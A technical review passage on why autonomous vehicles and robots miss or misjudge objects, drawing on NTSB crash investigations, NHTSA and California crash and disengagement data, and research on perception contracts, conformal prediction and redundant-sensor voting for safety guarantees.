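The clearest recent record of an undetected vehicle comes from driver assistance, where the driver must still watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free motorway driving system, hit a stationary car at night. One person died near San Antonio, Texas, and two died in Philadelphia. In both crashes, neither the car nor the driver braked or steered away.

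The Philadelphia car was travelling at about 71 mph in a 45 mph zone. It recorded what its combined radar and camera system detected in the two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, the system detected a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved round the stopped cars. It detected no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds. It first detected the stationary car at 0.4 seconds, from 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The camera by itself never reported a threat.

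With the parameters of the earlier RSS examples, a car at this speed must begin responding about 128 metres before a stationary vehicle. A verified planner whose input showed no vehicle would have driven on, as the Ford did, and detection at 15 metres would have come too late for any planner.

Even with timely detection, the car might not have slowed down, because above 65 mph Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told NTSB that the system might otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped cars and brake suddenly in traffic. As at Tempe, engineers had dealt with the risk of false detections by limiting how the car reacts. If the system had detected a stopped car in time and the cruise control had not slowed for it, an investigator would see a decision error, although the rule exists only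 because perception is unreliable.

NTSB concluded that the drivers' failure to respond was probably the main cause of both crashes. One driver was distracted, and the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. In the San Antonio case, NTSB listed the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. It also judged that both situations were probably beyond what Ford's collision avoidance systems could handle at the time. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to have emergency braking that avoids stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night.

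Investigators chose these two crashes because people died, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misses are. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its driver assistance to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Three were fatal, including these two. The reports are probably incomplete, since Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators a month after it happened.

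### Cases in which the car had seen the object

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, has recalled its software several times, and some of those recalls appear to involve problems other than detection. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and it stuck out across two lanes. Waymo said in February 2024 that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck were oriented differently.

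A formally verified planner might have prevented these collisions. RSS does not rely on predicting where a vehicle intends to go, so if the pickup's position and outline in the list were correct, an RSS check would have required the car to respond once the two vehicles were too close.

Waymo's June 2024 recall is harder to classify. An empty car had driven into a telephone pole in an alley while pulling over. According to the recall report, such a collision could happen if the map showed no hard edge between the road and the pole and the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The car had detected something at that spot but rated it as fairly harmless, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would call a semantic error. A verified planner would have stopped if it treated every listed object as an obstacle, but not if it disregarded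 objects with low scores.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop sign. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a bus that was letting children off. According to the agency's summary, the car stopped beside the bus and then drove around the front of it. The car had clearly detected the bus, since it steered around it, but Waymo said the lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's position. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar violations, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

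Outsiders cannot tell whether the software failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and applied the wrong rule. Either way, a proof of collision avoidance would probably not have helped. The RSS distance rules do not require a car to stop for a bus that it can pass at a safe distance, so a planner could satisfy them and still pass the bus illegally while children were crossing.

### Who hit whom

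Individual cases can't show what is typical. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) describes the agency's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system (ADS) had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Analysts read each report and coded the type of crash, its location, and what the automated vehicle was doing, but not whether perception had failed.

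The three most common crash types account for 72 percent of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles. In most of them, another vehicle hit the automated one.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Other vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | ADS vehicle hit the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 435 | 12 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 285 | 18 |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 287 | 191 | 10 |

(The rear-end figures add up to 447 because the published total is one lower than the sum of its parts. The last row also includes 86 crashes of other kinds.)

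Crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one make up 63 percent of the light-vehicle total, not counting the rarer types. The ADS vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes with the system engaged. In some of the sideswipes, a passing car hit a door that a passenger had just opened. Neither a better object list nor a formally verified planner would have prevented most of these crashes.

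Ghosts are a possible exception, because a car that brakes for one and is hit from behind counts as the vehicle that was hit. Among crashes in which an automated vehicle was hit from behind with its system engaged, the vehicle was slowing down in 9 percent of those without a safety driver and 17 percent of those with one, about 50 crashes in all. Most of these vehicles were presumably slowing for traffic or a signal. Some of the vehicles recorded as stopped may have stopped for a ghost, but the coding would not distinguish them from cars waiting at a red light.

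The crashes most likely to involve a missed object are those in which the automated vehicle drove forwards into something other than moving traffic. Wiacek counts 144 of them, of which 111 involved stationary or other objects, 21 pedestrians or animals, and 12 parked vehicles. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, examines the 127 that happened with the system engaged, about a tenth of all crashes with the system engaged. The vehicles hit fallen debris, speed bumps, chains, cables, automatic gate arms, animals, pedestrians and parked cars. In one report, a car drove into a chain hanging across part of a car park. In another, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire.

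A detector could easily miss a thin chain, a low piece of debris or the mattress in the earlier example. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. But the coding does not show whether the car had detected the object it hit. A car may have detected a speed bump and crossed it too fast, or hit an animal that ran out too late for any planner to stop. Espeland stresses that the figures are descriptive and are not claims about safety.

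California's crash reports show a similar pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, started with 618 reports published by January 2024 and kept the 322 in which the vehicle was in autonomous mode and exactly two parties were involved. This filter excludes chain collisions and crashes with no second party. Rear-end scenarios make up 59 percent of the remainder, and the most common was a collision with a lead vehicle that had stopped. The automated vehicles were damaged most often on the rear bumper.

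Li and colleagues looked for causes in only 15 crashes, all between vehicles travelling in different directions at intersections. They analysed the behaviour of the human drivers because their method was designed for people. Nine of the 15 drivers had run a stop sign or a red light. They suggest that automated vehicles may perceive risks behind them poorly, but they infer this from how often other cars rear-ended them, and the study contains no data on what the vehicles had detected.

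Only 17 of the 322 crashes in this sample happened at intersections, but these were more serious. A fifth of them severely damaged the automated vehicle, compared with under 3 percent of all the crashes. A count that weights every crash equally is therefore a poor guide to the causes of serious ones, and there are still too few serious crashes to calculate reliable percentages.

### What companies write when a driver takes over

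California is the main public source of data on technical causes. Companies that test automated vehicles there must report every disengagement, when the vehicle leaves automated mode or a human takes over, and describe what led to it. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation.

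Companies reuse stock phrases in their reports, so there were only 238 distinct descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023. Khan and colleagues read and categorized each description, then counted how many reports used it. Over the two years, prediction accounted for 24 percent of the reports with a known cause, planning for 21, perception for 17, and hardware and software faults for 17. Inaccurate object detection alone accounted for 12 percent.

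The shares changed sharply from one year to the next.

| Category | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation and maps | 11% | 6% |
| Perception | 21% | 13% |
| Prediction | 19% | 31% |
| Planning | 29% | 8% |
| Control of the vehicle | 7% | 17% |
| Hardware and software | 12% | 24% |
| Causes outside the ADS | 2% | 1% |

The technology is unlikely to have changed this much in a year, but the mix of companies and their wording did change. Apple filed 62 percent of all the reports. It attributed 25 percent of its disengagements to prediction in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023. Its 2023 share amounts to about 1,900 of the 1,980 reports the whole industry filed in that category. Prediction therefore ranks first in 2023 almost entirely because of how Apple described its disengagements.

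The share of disengagements attributed to perception also varies widely between companies. The software company aiMotive attributed 85 percent of its 708 disengagements in 2023 to perception, and these made up more than 70 percent of all perception reports that year. Waymo's share fell from 45 percent in 2022 to 25 percent in 2023, but Waymo filed only about 200 reports a year. Motional attributed at least 90 percent of its disengagements in both years to hardware and software. These differences may come from the vehicles, or only from the prompts that each company gives its test drivers.

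Companies also differ in what they count. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulates what would have happened without the intervention and disregards the event if the outcome would have been harmless. Test drivers initiated 86 percent of disengagements, some only as a precaution. Disengagements therefore often reflect a driver's unease, and few come close to a crash. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites an earlier study of Californian data up to January 2017 that found one accident for every 178 disengagements.

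Ward used a different method on the 2023 data. He reduced 6,584 reports to 312 distinct descriptions, then used software to identify ten recurring topics in the wording and sort the descriptions into eight clusters with similar topics. He named each cluster after its most common words. The largest cluster contained 3,566 reports, 1,926 of which he attributed to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

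Khan and colleagues found almost the same number, but they used the same sentences, so their result isn't independent support for the importance of prediction. The figure of 1,926 is also very close to the 1,900 or so reports from Apple, and the clusters group descriptions by vocabulary, which differs between companies as well as between causes. The agreement shows that two methods can sort the same phrases in the same way, but the phrases could still be inaccurate.

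### How large perception's share is

Even if the descriptions were accurate, perception's share would depend on what counts as perception. For a proof about a planner, maps and the car's position count too. Adding localisation to perception in Khan and colleagues' figures for 2022 and 2023 raises the share from 17 to 26 percent. Prediction and planning together account for 45 percent.

Grouping prediction with perception instead of planning reverses the result, with 50 percent for perception, localisation and prediction and 21 percent for planning. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 that used a similar grouping, counting wrong predictions of other road users' paths as errors in the car's "world model", along with missed objects, ghost objects and map errors. These errors made up half of the shortcomings it identified. Another study they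 summarise, of 5,731 disengagements between 2014 and 2018, attributed 21 percent to perception and 35 percent to planning. It excluded about 147,000 reports from two companies because their descriptions were too uniform to use.

Both groupings are reasonable, because a wrong prediction can come from a perception error or from the forecast itself. At Tempe, the software predicted the wrong path partly because the object list had the wrong type. With the towed pickup, Waymo says the error was in the forecast. A company that writes "incorrect prediction" on a form could mean either. The claim that perception causes most disengagements is therefore false under the narrow definition, and under the broadest one perception accounts for about half.

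NHTSA's data give only a rough upper limit on the share of automated-vehicle crashes caused by perception errors. In 63 percent of the light-vehicle crashes, another vehicle hit the automated one in a rear-end, sideswipe or backing collision. If perception errors caused all the other crashes, their share would be 37 percent, plus a few points for collisions that happened because the automated vehicle braked for something that wasn't there. The real figure is probably much lower, since the 37 percent includes crashes in which animals ran into the road or other drivers turned across the car's path. The data give no lower limit, because nobody coded the crashes by cause. It is fairly safe to conclude that perception errors are not the immediate cause of most reported ADS crashes, but most of those crashes are minor, and the conclusion may not hold for fatal ones.

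There is strong evidence that driver assistance systems miss stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. It includes the log from Philadelphia and Ford's statement that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to be confident enough to brake in such conditions. The number of crashes this causes is unknown. The evidence is also of little use for judging robotaxis, most of which carry lidar and more sensors.

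For human drivers, an older NHTSA analysis of 1,183 crash reports, cited by Khan and colleagues, attributed 44 percent of crashes to failures of recognition, such as inattention or looking without seeing, and 23 percent to bad decisions. Researchers could separate the two because they examined the crashes one by one. Doing the same for automated vehicles would require the object list for the seconds before each event. Investigators had that list for the Tempe crash and two seconds of it for the Philadelphia crash. California's disengagement form requires only a description, which can be as short as a phrase.

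## Guarantees that include a learned perception system

A planner proof is more useful if engineers can test what it assumes about perception. The assumption that perception is correct fails on most drives, so researchers have tried two weaker ones. The first is a perception contract, a stated bound on how far perception's output may be from the truth. The planner's proof then uses that bound. For the second, which is statistical, engineers measure a detector's errors on a set of examples and calculate how likely it is to do worse somewhere new.

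### Perception contracts

A fixed error margin, such as half a metre on the robot's position, is the simplest contract. Others allow different errors in different situations, for example larger ones at long range. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra define a contract as a map *M* that gives, for every true state *x*, the set *M*(*x*) of outputs that perception may produce there. The contract has to meet two conditions for a set *R* of safe states:

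- Conformance: in every state *x* in *R*, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, perception's actual output lies in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: in every state *x* in *R*, the controller's response to any output in *M*(*x*) takes the car to another state in *R*.

Safety then follows by induction. If the car is in *R* at one step, conformance guarantees that perception's output is in *M*(*x*), and correctness guarantees that the controller's response keeps the car in *R* at the next step.

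The two conditions need different kinds of evidence. Correctness involves only the controller, the car's motion and the contract. Engineers can write all three as formulas, so software can check correctness without any images. Conformance depends on how a neural network performs in rain, fog and darkness, which researchers have so far only tested on data. They have used contracts in this way to verify a camera-based lane-keeping system, automated drone landing and formation flight.

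In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) keep the same division but use probabilities. They verify a model in which each perception outcome has a range of possible probabilities, then check whether the model fits where the system will operate.

### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A contract specifies which outputs the perception system may produce for each true state, but on the road the controller receives only the output. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards from an output *y* to its preimage *M*⁻¹(*y*), the set of all states for which the contract allows *y*. If the contract allows an error of up to 10 percent in distance and the perception system outputs a distance of 50 metres to the car ahead, the true distance is between 45.5 and 55.6 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were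 45.5 metres.

In general, the method needs a risk function that ranks states. Any command that keeps a riskier state inside *R* must also keep a less risky one inside *R*. The software finds the riskiest state that belongs to both *M*⁻¹(*y*) and *R*, and gives the controller the output that perfect perception would produce in that state. Miao and colleagues prove that the car never leaves *R* if perception conforms to the contract. Conformance ensures that the true state is in *M*⁻¹(*y*), so it is at most as risky as the state the software picked. The controller's command keeps the picked state inside *R*, so by the definition of the ranking it also keeps the true state inside *R*.

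Following distance suits such a ranking because braking that is hard enough for a near car is also hard enough for a distant one. Lane keeping suits it less well because steering right is safe near the left edge of a lane but dangerous near the right edge, so neither state can safely be treated as the other. Miao and colleagues combine heading, lane position and distance into one score with weights they found by trial, but they don't prove that the score meets the theorem's condition.

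The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another car. One neural network, YOLO, located the car ahead, and another, LaneNet, located the lane markings. The tests covered 54 scenarios, which combined three tracks, six weather settings and three steering controllers.

| What the controller received | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
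| Estimates from the neural networks | 9 |
| Estimates corrected for the riskiest state | 42 |

Without correction, the car was safe only in the 9 clear-weather scenarios. In fog and rain, it always left its lane or hit the car ahead. The speed controller included an RSS braking rule, but the rule used the same faulty estimates. Correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and in these the car took on average only 2.8 percent longer to finish than with perfect perception.

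The theorem implies 45 rescues, and the shortfall comes from failures of conformance. Miao and colleagues learned the preimage from data instead of deriving it from a proven contract. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of answers instead of a single one, on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. On data from scenarios outside its training set, the spread contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, so the theorem's assumption failed for about one reading in 11. They found such failures in all 12 scenarios that the correction had not rescued. They acknowledge that any method that learns the preimage from data will have this problem.

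Nine of those 12 scenarios used the same steering controller, and none used the simplest one. This may be because each controller takes the car through different positions, so the camera sees different things, and a contract fitted to one controller's driving may fit another's less well.

A contract can also cover missed objects, but to be usable it has to rule out misses within some distance. If it allowed the output "no car ahead" when a car is just ahead, the controller would have to plan for that riskiest case every time it received that output, and it would stop on an empty road. The distance within which misses are ruled out limits the car's speed, as the range of the lidar algorithm does in Synergistic Simplex. The guarantee also requires showing that the detector never misses anything within that distance, which is much harder for a neural network than for the lidar algorithm.

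### Staying near the training data

An earlier method limits where the vehicle may go. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, trained a network to estimate a robot's position from camera images and bounded its error only in a "trusted domain" near the training data. One of their bounds starts from the network's error *e* at a training example. If the error can change by at most *L* per metre, then it is at most *e* + *Ld* at a distance of *d* metres from that example.

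Chou and colleagues use the error bound to calculate a tube around each planned path, wide enough to contain the robot's actual path despite errors in perception and motion. The planner rejects any path whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain. They prove that the robot then reaches its goal without a collision, as long as constants such as *L* are large enough. They estimate these constants from samples, but the method's stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

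In simulation, a car with a perception system trained on 250,000 images stayed inside the tubes around its planned paths in all 150 trials. When the planner ignored the limits of the trusted domain, the car left the tube in 90 of the 150 trials. In one of these, the path led out of the area that the training images covered, and the car crashed because it steered by a wrong position estimate.

The network only had to estimate the car's location, because the software was given the positions of the obstacles. The guarantee therefore allows for errors in the car's estimated location, but it doesn't cover obstacles missing from the map, such as a mattress.

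### Conformal prediction

Engineers can often measure a detector's errors without knowing a limit that the errors never exceed. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record a detector's largest error in each of 19 rooms, then take the detector into a 20th. If nothing sets the 20th room apart, the largest of the 20 errors is equally likely to come from any room, so the chance that it comes from the new one is 1 in 20. There is therefore at least a 95 percent chance that the largest error in the new room is no larger than the largest in the first 19.

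For *N* examples and an acceptable failure probability *ε*, engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. With 400 rooms and *ε* = 0.15, this is the 341st error. If the position is greater than *N*, the method gives no finite bound, so *N* has to be at least 1/*ε* − 1. Eighteen rooms, for example, are too few for *ε* = 0.05.

The argument requires the examples and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same collection of rooms meet this condition. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, which the simple calculation of a risk-based RSS margin assumes.

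The 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 rooms that the engineers might have drawn, and they may have drawn an easy set. In a stricter version of the method, they allow for this by aiming for a higher success rate. With 400 rooms, they have to aim for about 89 percent to be 99 percent confident of a success rate of at least 85 percent.

### Enlarging the boxes

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used this stricter version on a four-legged robot that walks among chairs. An existing neural network, 3DETR, draws boxes around the objects in the robot's depth-camera data. For each of 400 simulated rooms, Dixit and colleagues calculated how far the boxes had to grow on every side to cover all the chairs visible from each of 2,000 positions. For *ε* = 0.15, the calibration gave a margin of 0.75 metres. The robot adds this margin to every box it detects and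 passes the enlarged boxes to a planner that is safe when given correct obstacles. In a new room of the same kind, the whole system avoids collisions with a probability of at least 85 percent.

The calibration uses the worst position in each room because larger boxes change the robot's route. On a new route, the camera sees the chairs from different angles, so error rates measured along the old route no longer apply. A margin that is sufficient from every position works for any route.

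The experiments support calibrating for the worst position. When Dixit and colleagues calibrated on the average over positions instead, the margin was only 0.05 metres, and the robot collided in 14 percent of 100 new simulated rooms. With the worst-position margin, it had no collisions. The average-based method mistook part of a chair for free space in 54 percent of rooms, which rose to 64 percent when they changed one weight in the planner. For the worst-case method, the same change raised the share from 0 to 2 percent.

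Adding 0.75 metres to every side of a chair could block much of an 8-metre room. The robot avoids this by combining views. If the guarantee holds in a room, every chair lies inside the enlarged boxes from every view, so the robot can treat only the overlap as occupied. After a few views, the overlap is much smaller than the boxes from any single view.

On a real robot, the method avoided collisions in 27 of 30 chair arrangements (90 percent), while the average-based method collided in half of them. This result is consistent with the guaranteed rate of 85 percent, but a true rate of about 75 percent could also plausibly produce it.

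The calibration counts only chairs that the robot can see from each position. The planner handles chairs hidden behind others. It divides the room into free, occupied and unknown space, and lets the robot enter only states from which it can remain in free space. If the goal is out of sight, the robot first walks to the edge of the free space to look further. This approach resembles the RSS rule for hidden areas, but it needs no assumption about how fast something might emerge because the obstacles don't move. The robot travels at no more than 0.8 m/s.

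A chair in plain view that the detector misses does count toward a room's error in the calibration data. The nearest other box has to grow until it covers the chair, which makes the error very large. If there are no boxes at all, no margin is enough and the error is infinite. The guarantee therefore includes missed objects, but enlarging boxes can do little about them, so the guarantee holds only if the detector rarely misses a chair completely.

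Later work refines this approach. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines the same kind of calibration with a controller designed so that a safe command always exists. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error bound vary with the state, which makes the statistical approach more like a perception contract. For camera images, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates the four coordinates of each bounding box separately and applies a correction so that the guarantee holds for the whole box.

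### Calibrating for missed objects

Detectors produce many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and discard those below a threshold, which is often why an object is missing from the object list. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) introduces *SeqCRC*, a method that calibrates this threshold so that the guarantee also covers undetected objects. Its main version checks only whether the detector keeps enough boxes, regardless of where they are in the image. Requiring a box close to each real object can quickly push the threshold so low that the detector keeps a great many boxes.

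Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false alarms this produces on road images. They counted an object as detected only if the detector put a box of the right type in the right place, and they allowed it to miss an average of 20 percent of the objects in an image. Within this limit, the detector produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in a small collection of photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In a larger set of driving images, it produced between 43 and 117 per image at night. A car that braked for all of these false alarms could not drive.

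Taylor and colleagues propose letting engineers choose how many false alarms, *λ*, they would accept to avoid one miss. The software then keeps every box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + *λ*). For *λ* = 99, it keeps every box that is at least 1 percent likely to be real. The researchers have not yet combined this rule with a guarantee on misses.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead models failed detections directly. Its system, CORE, uses a vision-language model (one that can answer questions about images) to recognise hazards that shape alone does not reveal, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or a gap between cones that close off an aisle. A control barrier function then keeps the robot out of these areas.

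The safety argument starts from a function *m*(*r*), a lower limit on the probability that one look detects a hazard at distance *r*. The chance that *k* independent looks all miss the hazard is then at most (1 − *m*(*r*))ᵏ. Ravichandran and colleagues consider the quantity *c*/(*r* + *ℓ*), where *r* is the distance to the nearest undetected hazard and *c* and *ℓ* are positive constants. This quantity is small when the hazard is far away and reaches *c*/*ℓ* when the robot enters the hazard. Each look that finds nothing lowers the quantity's expected value, because it makes a nearby hazard less likely, while moving forward can raise it.

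The robot must look often enough to keep the expected value at or below (*δ* − *γ*)*c*/*ℓ*. Ville's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative random quantity ever climbs far above an expected value that does not rise. Here, the probability of ever entering an undetected hazard is therefore at most *δ* − *γ*. Adding *γ*, the share of situations in which *m* is too optimistic, gives a total risk of at most *δ*. For example, if *γ* is zero and *δ* is 0.1, the robot must keep the expected value at or below a tenth of the value reached on entering a hazard.

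In a test on 100 images, the vision-language model identified unsafe areas correctly 85 percent of the time, and Ravichandran and colleagues used 75 percent as a cautious lower limit. At 0.35 m/s the robot takes about 11 seconds to cover 4 metres, which they count as enough time for three looks of about 3 seconds each. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6 percent. Their theorem guarantees that the robot completes at least 90 percent of its journeys safely. The robot handled 28 of 30 dangerous tasks correctly in simulation and 13 of 15 in the real world. In the experiments, however, the model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which leaves time for only two looks and raises the chance of missing both times to 6.3 percent.

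### From one environment to one hour

A 95 percent guarantee may be good enough for a slow robot among chairs, but for a car it has to be compared with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours. In a hypothetical calculation, a car has a 95 percent guarantee for each new environment, an environment is a stretch of road that takes one minute to drive, and only 1 in 1,000 perception failures leads to a fatal crash.

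| Quantity | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| New environments | 60 |
| Perception failures that the guarantee allows | 3 |
| Fatal crashes that the guarantee allows | 0.003, or one in about 330 hours |
| Target | 0.000000001, or one in a billion hours |

The guarantee allows a fatal crash rate three million times the target. Even if one environment were a whole day with ten hours of driving, the guarantee would allow one fatal crash in 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the target.

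These figures are upper bounds, and the real rate may be far lower. Dixit and colleagues' robot had no collisions in 100 simulated rooms, although its guarantee allowed up to 15. But that result only shows that the true rate is likely below about 3 percent.

Engineers also can't simply choose a smaller *ε*, because calibration would require too much labelled driving data. To meet the target in the one-minute example, perception could fail in at most 1 of every 60 million environments. Conformal prediction would then need about 60 million calibration examples, or a million hours of driving with every object correctly labelled. Without the assumption that only 1 failure in 1,000 is fatal, it would need a billion hours, the same amount that made it impractical to prove safety by testing.

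The percentage is also an average over environments. If fewer than 5 percent of them contain a mattress, a detector could miss every mattress and still meet a 95 percent guarantee.

### Why repeated looks may not help

A car's camera captures an object in many frames as the car approaches, so missing the object in a single frame rarely matters. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software keeps tracking the vehicle through short gaps in detection and loses it only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a crash.

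Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 10 percent of frames on average. The chance of 14 misses in a row, starting from a given frame, depends almost entirely on how strongly misses in different frames are correlated.

| Relation between misses | Chance of 14 in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100 trillion |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss half the time | 1 in 82,000 |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90 percent of the time | 1 in 39 |
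| The detector always misses 1 percent of vehicles, and misses the rest independently | 1 in 100 |

A report of only the detector's average accuracy would show the same 10 percent in every row. Independence is the least plausible of these cases because successive frames are a fraction of a second apart and show nearly the same scene. Fog, glare or an unusual shape that causes a miss in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

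*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also reports that, in simulated driving, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames in which the car detected the object. A car that detected the object in only a small share of frames could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

Engineers therefore can't calculate the probability of a hazard by multiplying the probabilities of errors in single frames. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose using those probabilities in a separate formula for each set of conditions, to put an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. In one of their examples, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong speed estimate, and the car turns left in front of it. Precipitation can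 cause a run of such errors, so a formula for dry weather would underestimate the probability in rain.

The certificate for CORE depends on the same point. The main text of the paper sets aside a third of the permitted risk, *γ*, for situations in which the detection model fails. The appendix, which contains the calculation, sets *γ* to zero, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge there that this is not conservative. If the vision-language model instead fails every time in a quarter of situations and works perfectly in the rest, the certificate drops from 90 to 75 percent, and looking again cannot improve it. In one simulated hospital trial, the model failed to list a wet-floor sign visible in its image.

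*Perceive With Confidence* avoids this problem by treating a whole room as one example. A room where the detector misses a chair counts as one bad room whether it misses the chair from one position or from every position, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how errors within a room are related. The drawback is that 400 rooms provide only 400 examples, however many images the robot takes in each.

Another approach is to predict when the detector is likely to miss something. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision model and rejects images on which the two diverge. On a standard collection of photographs, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people overall and 84.5 percent of those in the accepted images, where it still missed about one person in six.

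### When the road differs from the calibration data

All the statistical guarantees assume that the new situation resembles the examples, and weather and darkness easily break this assumption. In the driving images that Taylor and colleagues used, a threshold calibrated on clear days was meant to miss at most 20 percent of objects, but it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. In their bad-weather photographs, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25 percent of objects in fog.

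Calibrating separately for each condition brought the misses back within the limit but caused the additional false alarms described above. Like the micro-ODDs of Koopman and colleagues, this approach requires the car to detect which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone and could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. The guarantee for fog therefore depends on a second perception system, which can also fail in fog.

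Even careful experiments can test a system under conditions missing from its calibration data. Dixit and colleagues calibrated on simulated rooms with one to five chairs, then tested the real robot in rooms with four to eight. The robot did well, but strictly speaking the theorem did not cover rooms with six or more chairs.

Some methods tolerate some difference between calibration and deployment, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies one of them to safe planning. These methods have to allow for the size of the difference, but Taylor and colleagues point out that for one standard measure, the size is unknown in practice. If engineers could list everything that would be different on next year's roads, they could add it to the calibration set.

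Moving road users cause a further difficulty because they react to the car, and many planning methods assume that they don't. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) states this assumption and explains that it keeps the conformal guarantee valid. The assumption is false in a crowd, where people step aside for a robot or stop to let it pass. A safety margin calibrated on how people moved around the robot's old route may therefore be wrong for a new one. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the margin from the simulation. Its guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

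## Whether redundant sensors can make perception reliable enough

Engineers would need billions of hours of test data to show that a single perception system makes a dangerous error less than once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three systems that work in different ways and combining their outputs by vote. Each system can then be much less reliable than the combination, so engineers can test each one separately in a realistic time. The argument depends on how rarely the systems fail together, which is hard to measure.

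### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the probability of a safety-critical perception error to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour of driving. They based this number on airbags and on aviation, where it is the probability that a wing comes off in mid-air. The average American spends less than 300 hours a year on the road, so a typical driver would encounter one such error about every 3.3 million years. To test this rate directly, engineers would have to record 3.3 million cars for a year.

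The target is stricter than a limit on fatal crashes, because many dangerous errors end harmlessly. It is also not an agreed standard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the paper, still described how safe is safe enough as an unsettled question in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024).

In the voting scheme, each of the three subsystems decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. If one subsystem misses a stopped vehicle, the other two can still make the car brake. If one reports an obstacle that isn't there, the other two outvote it. The combined system therefore makes an error only when at least two subsystems make the same kind of error at the same time.

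If errors were independent, the probability that two subsystems both miss something would be the product of their separate probabilities. The paper makes a weaker assumption, called one-sided *c*-approximate independence:

P(both err) ≤ *c* × P(one errs) × P(the other errs).

Independent errors satisfy this with *c* = 1. With *c* = 100, the two errors may coincide 100 times as often as independent ones would.

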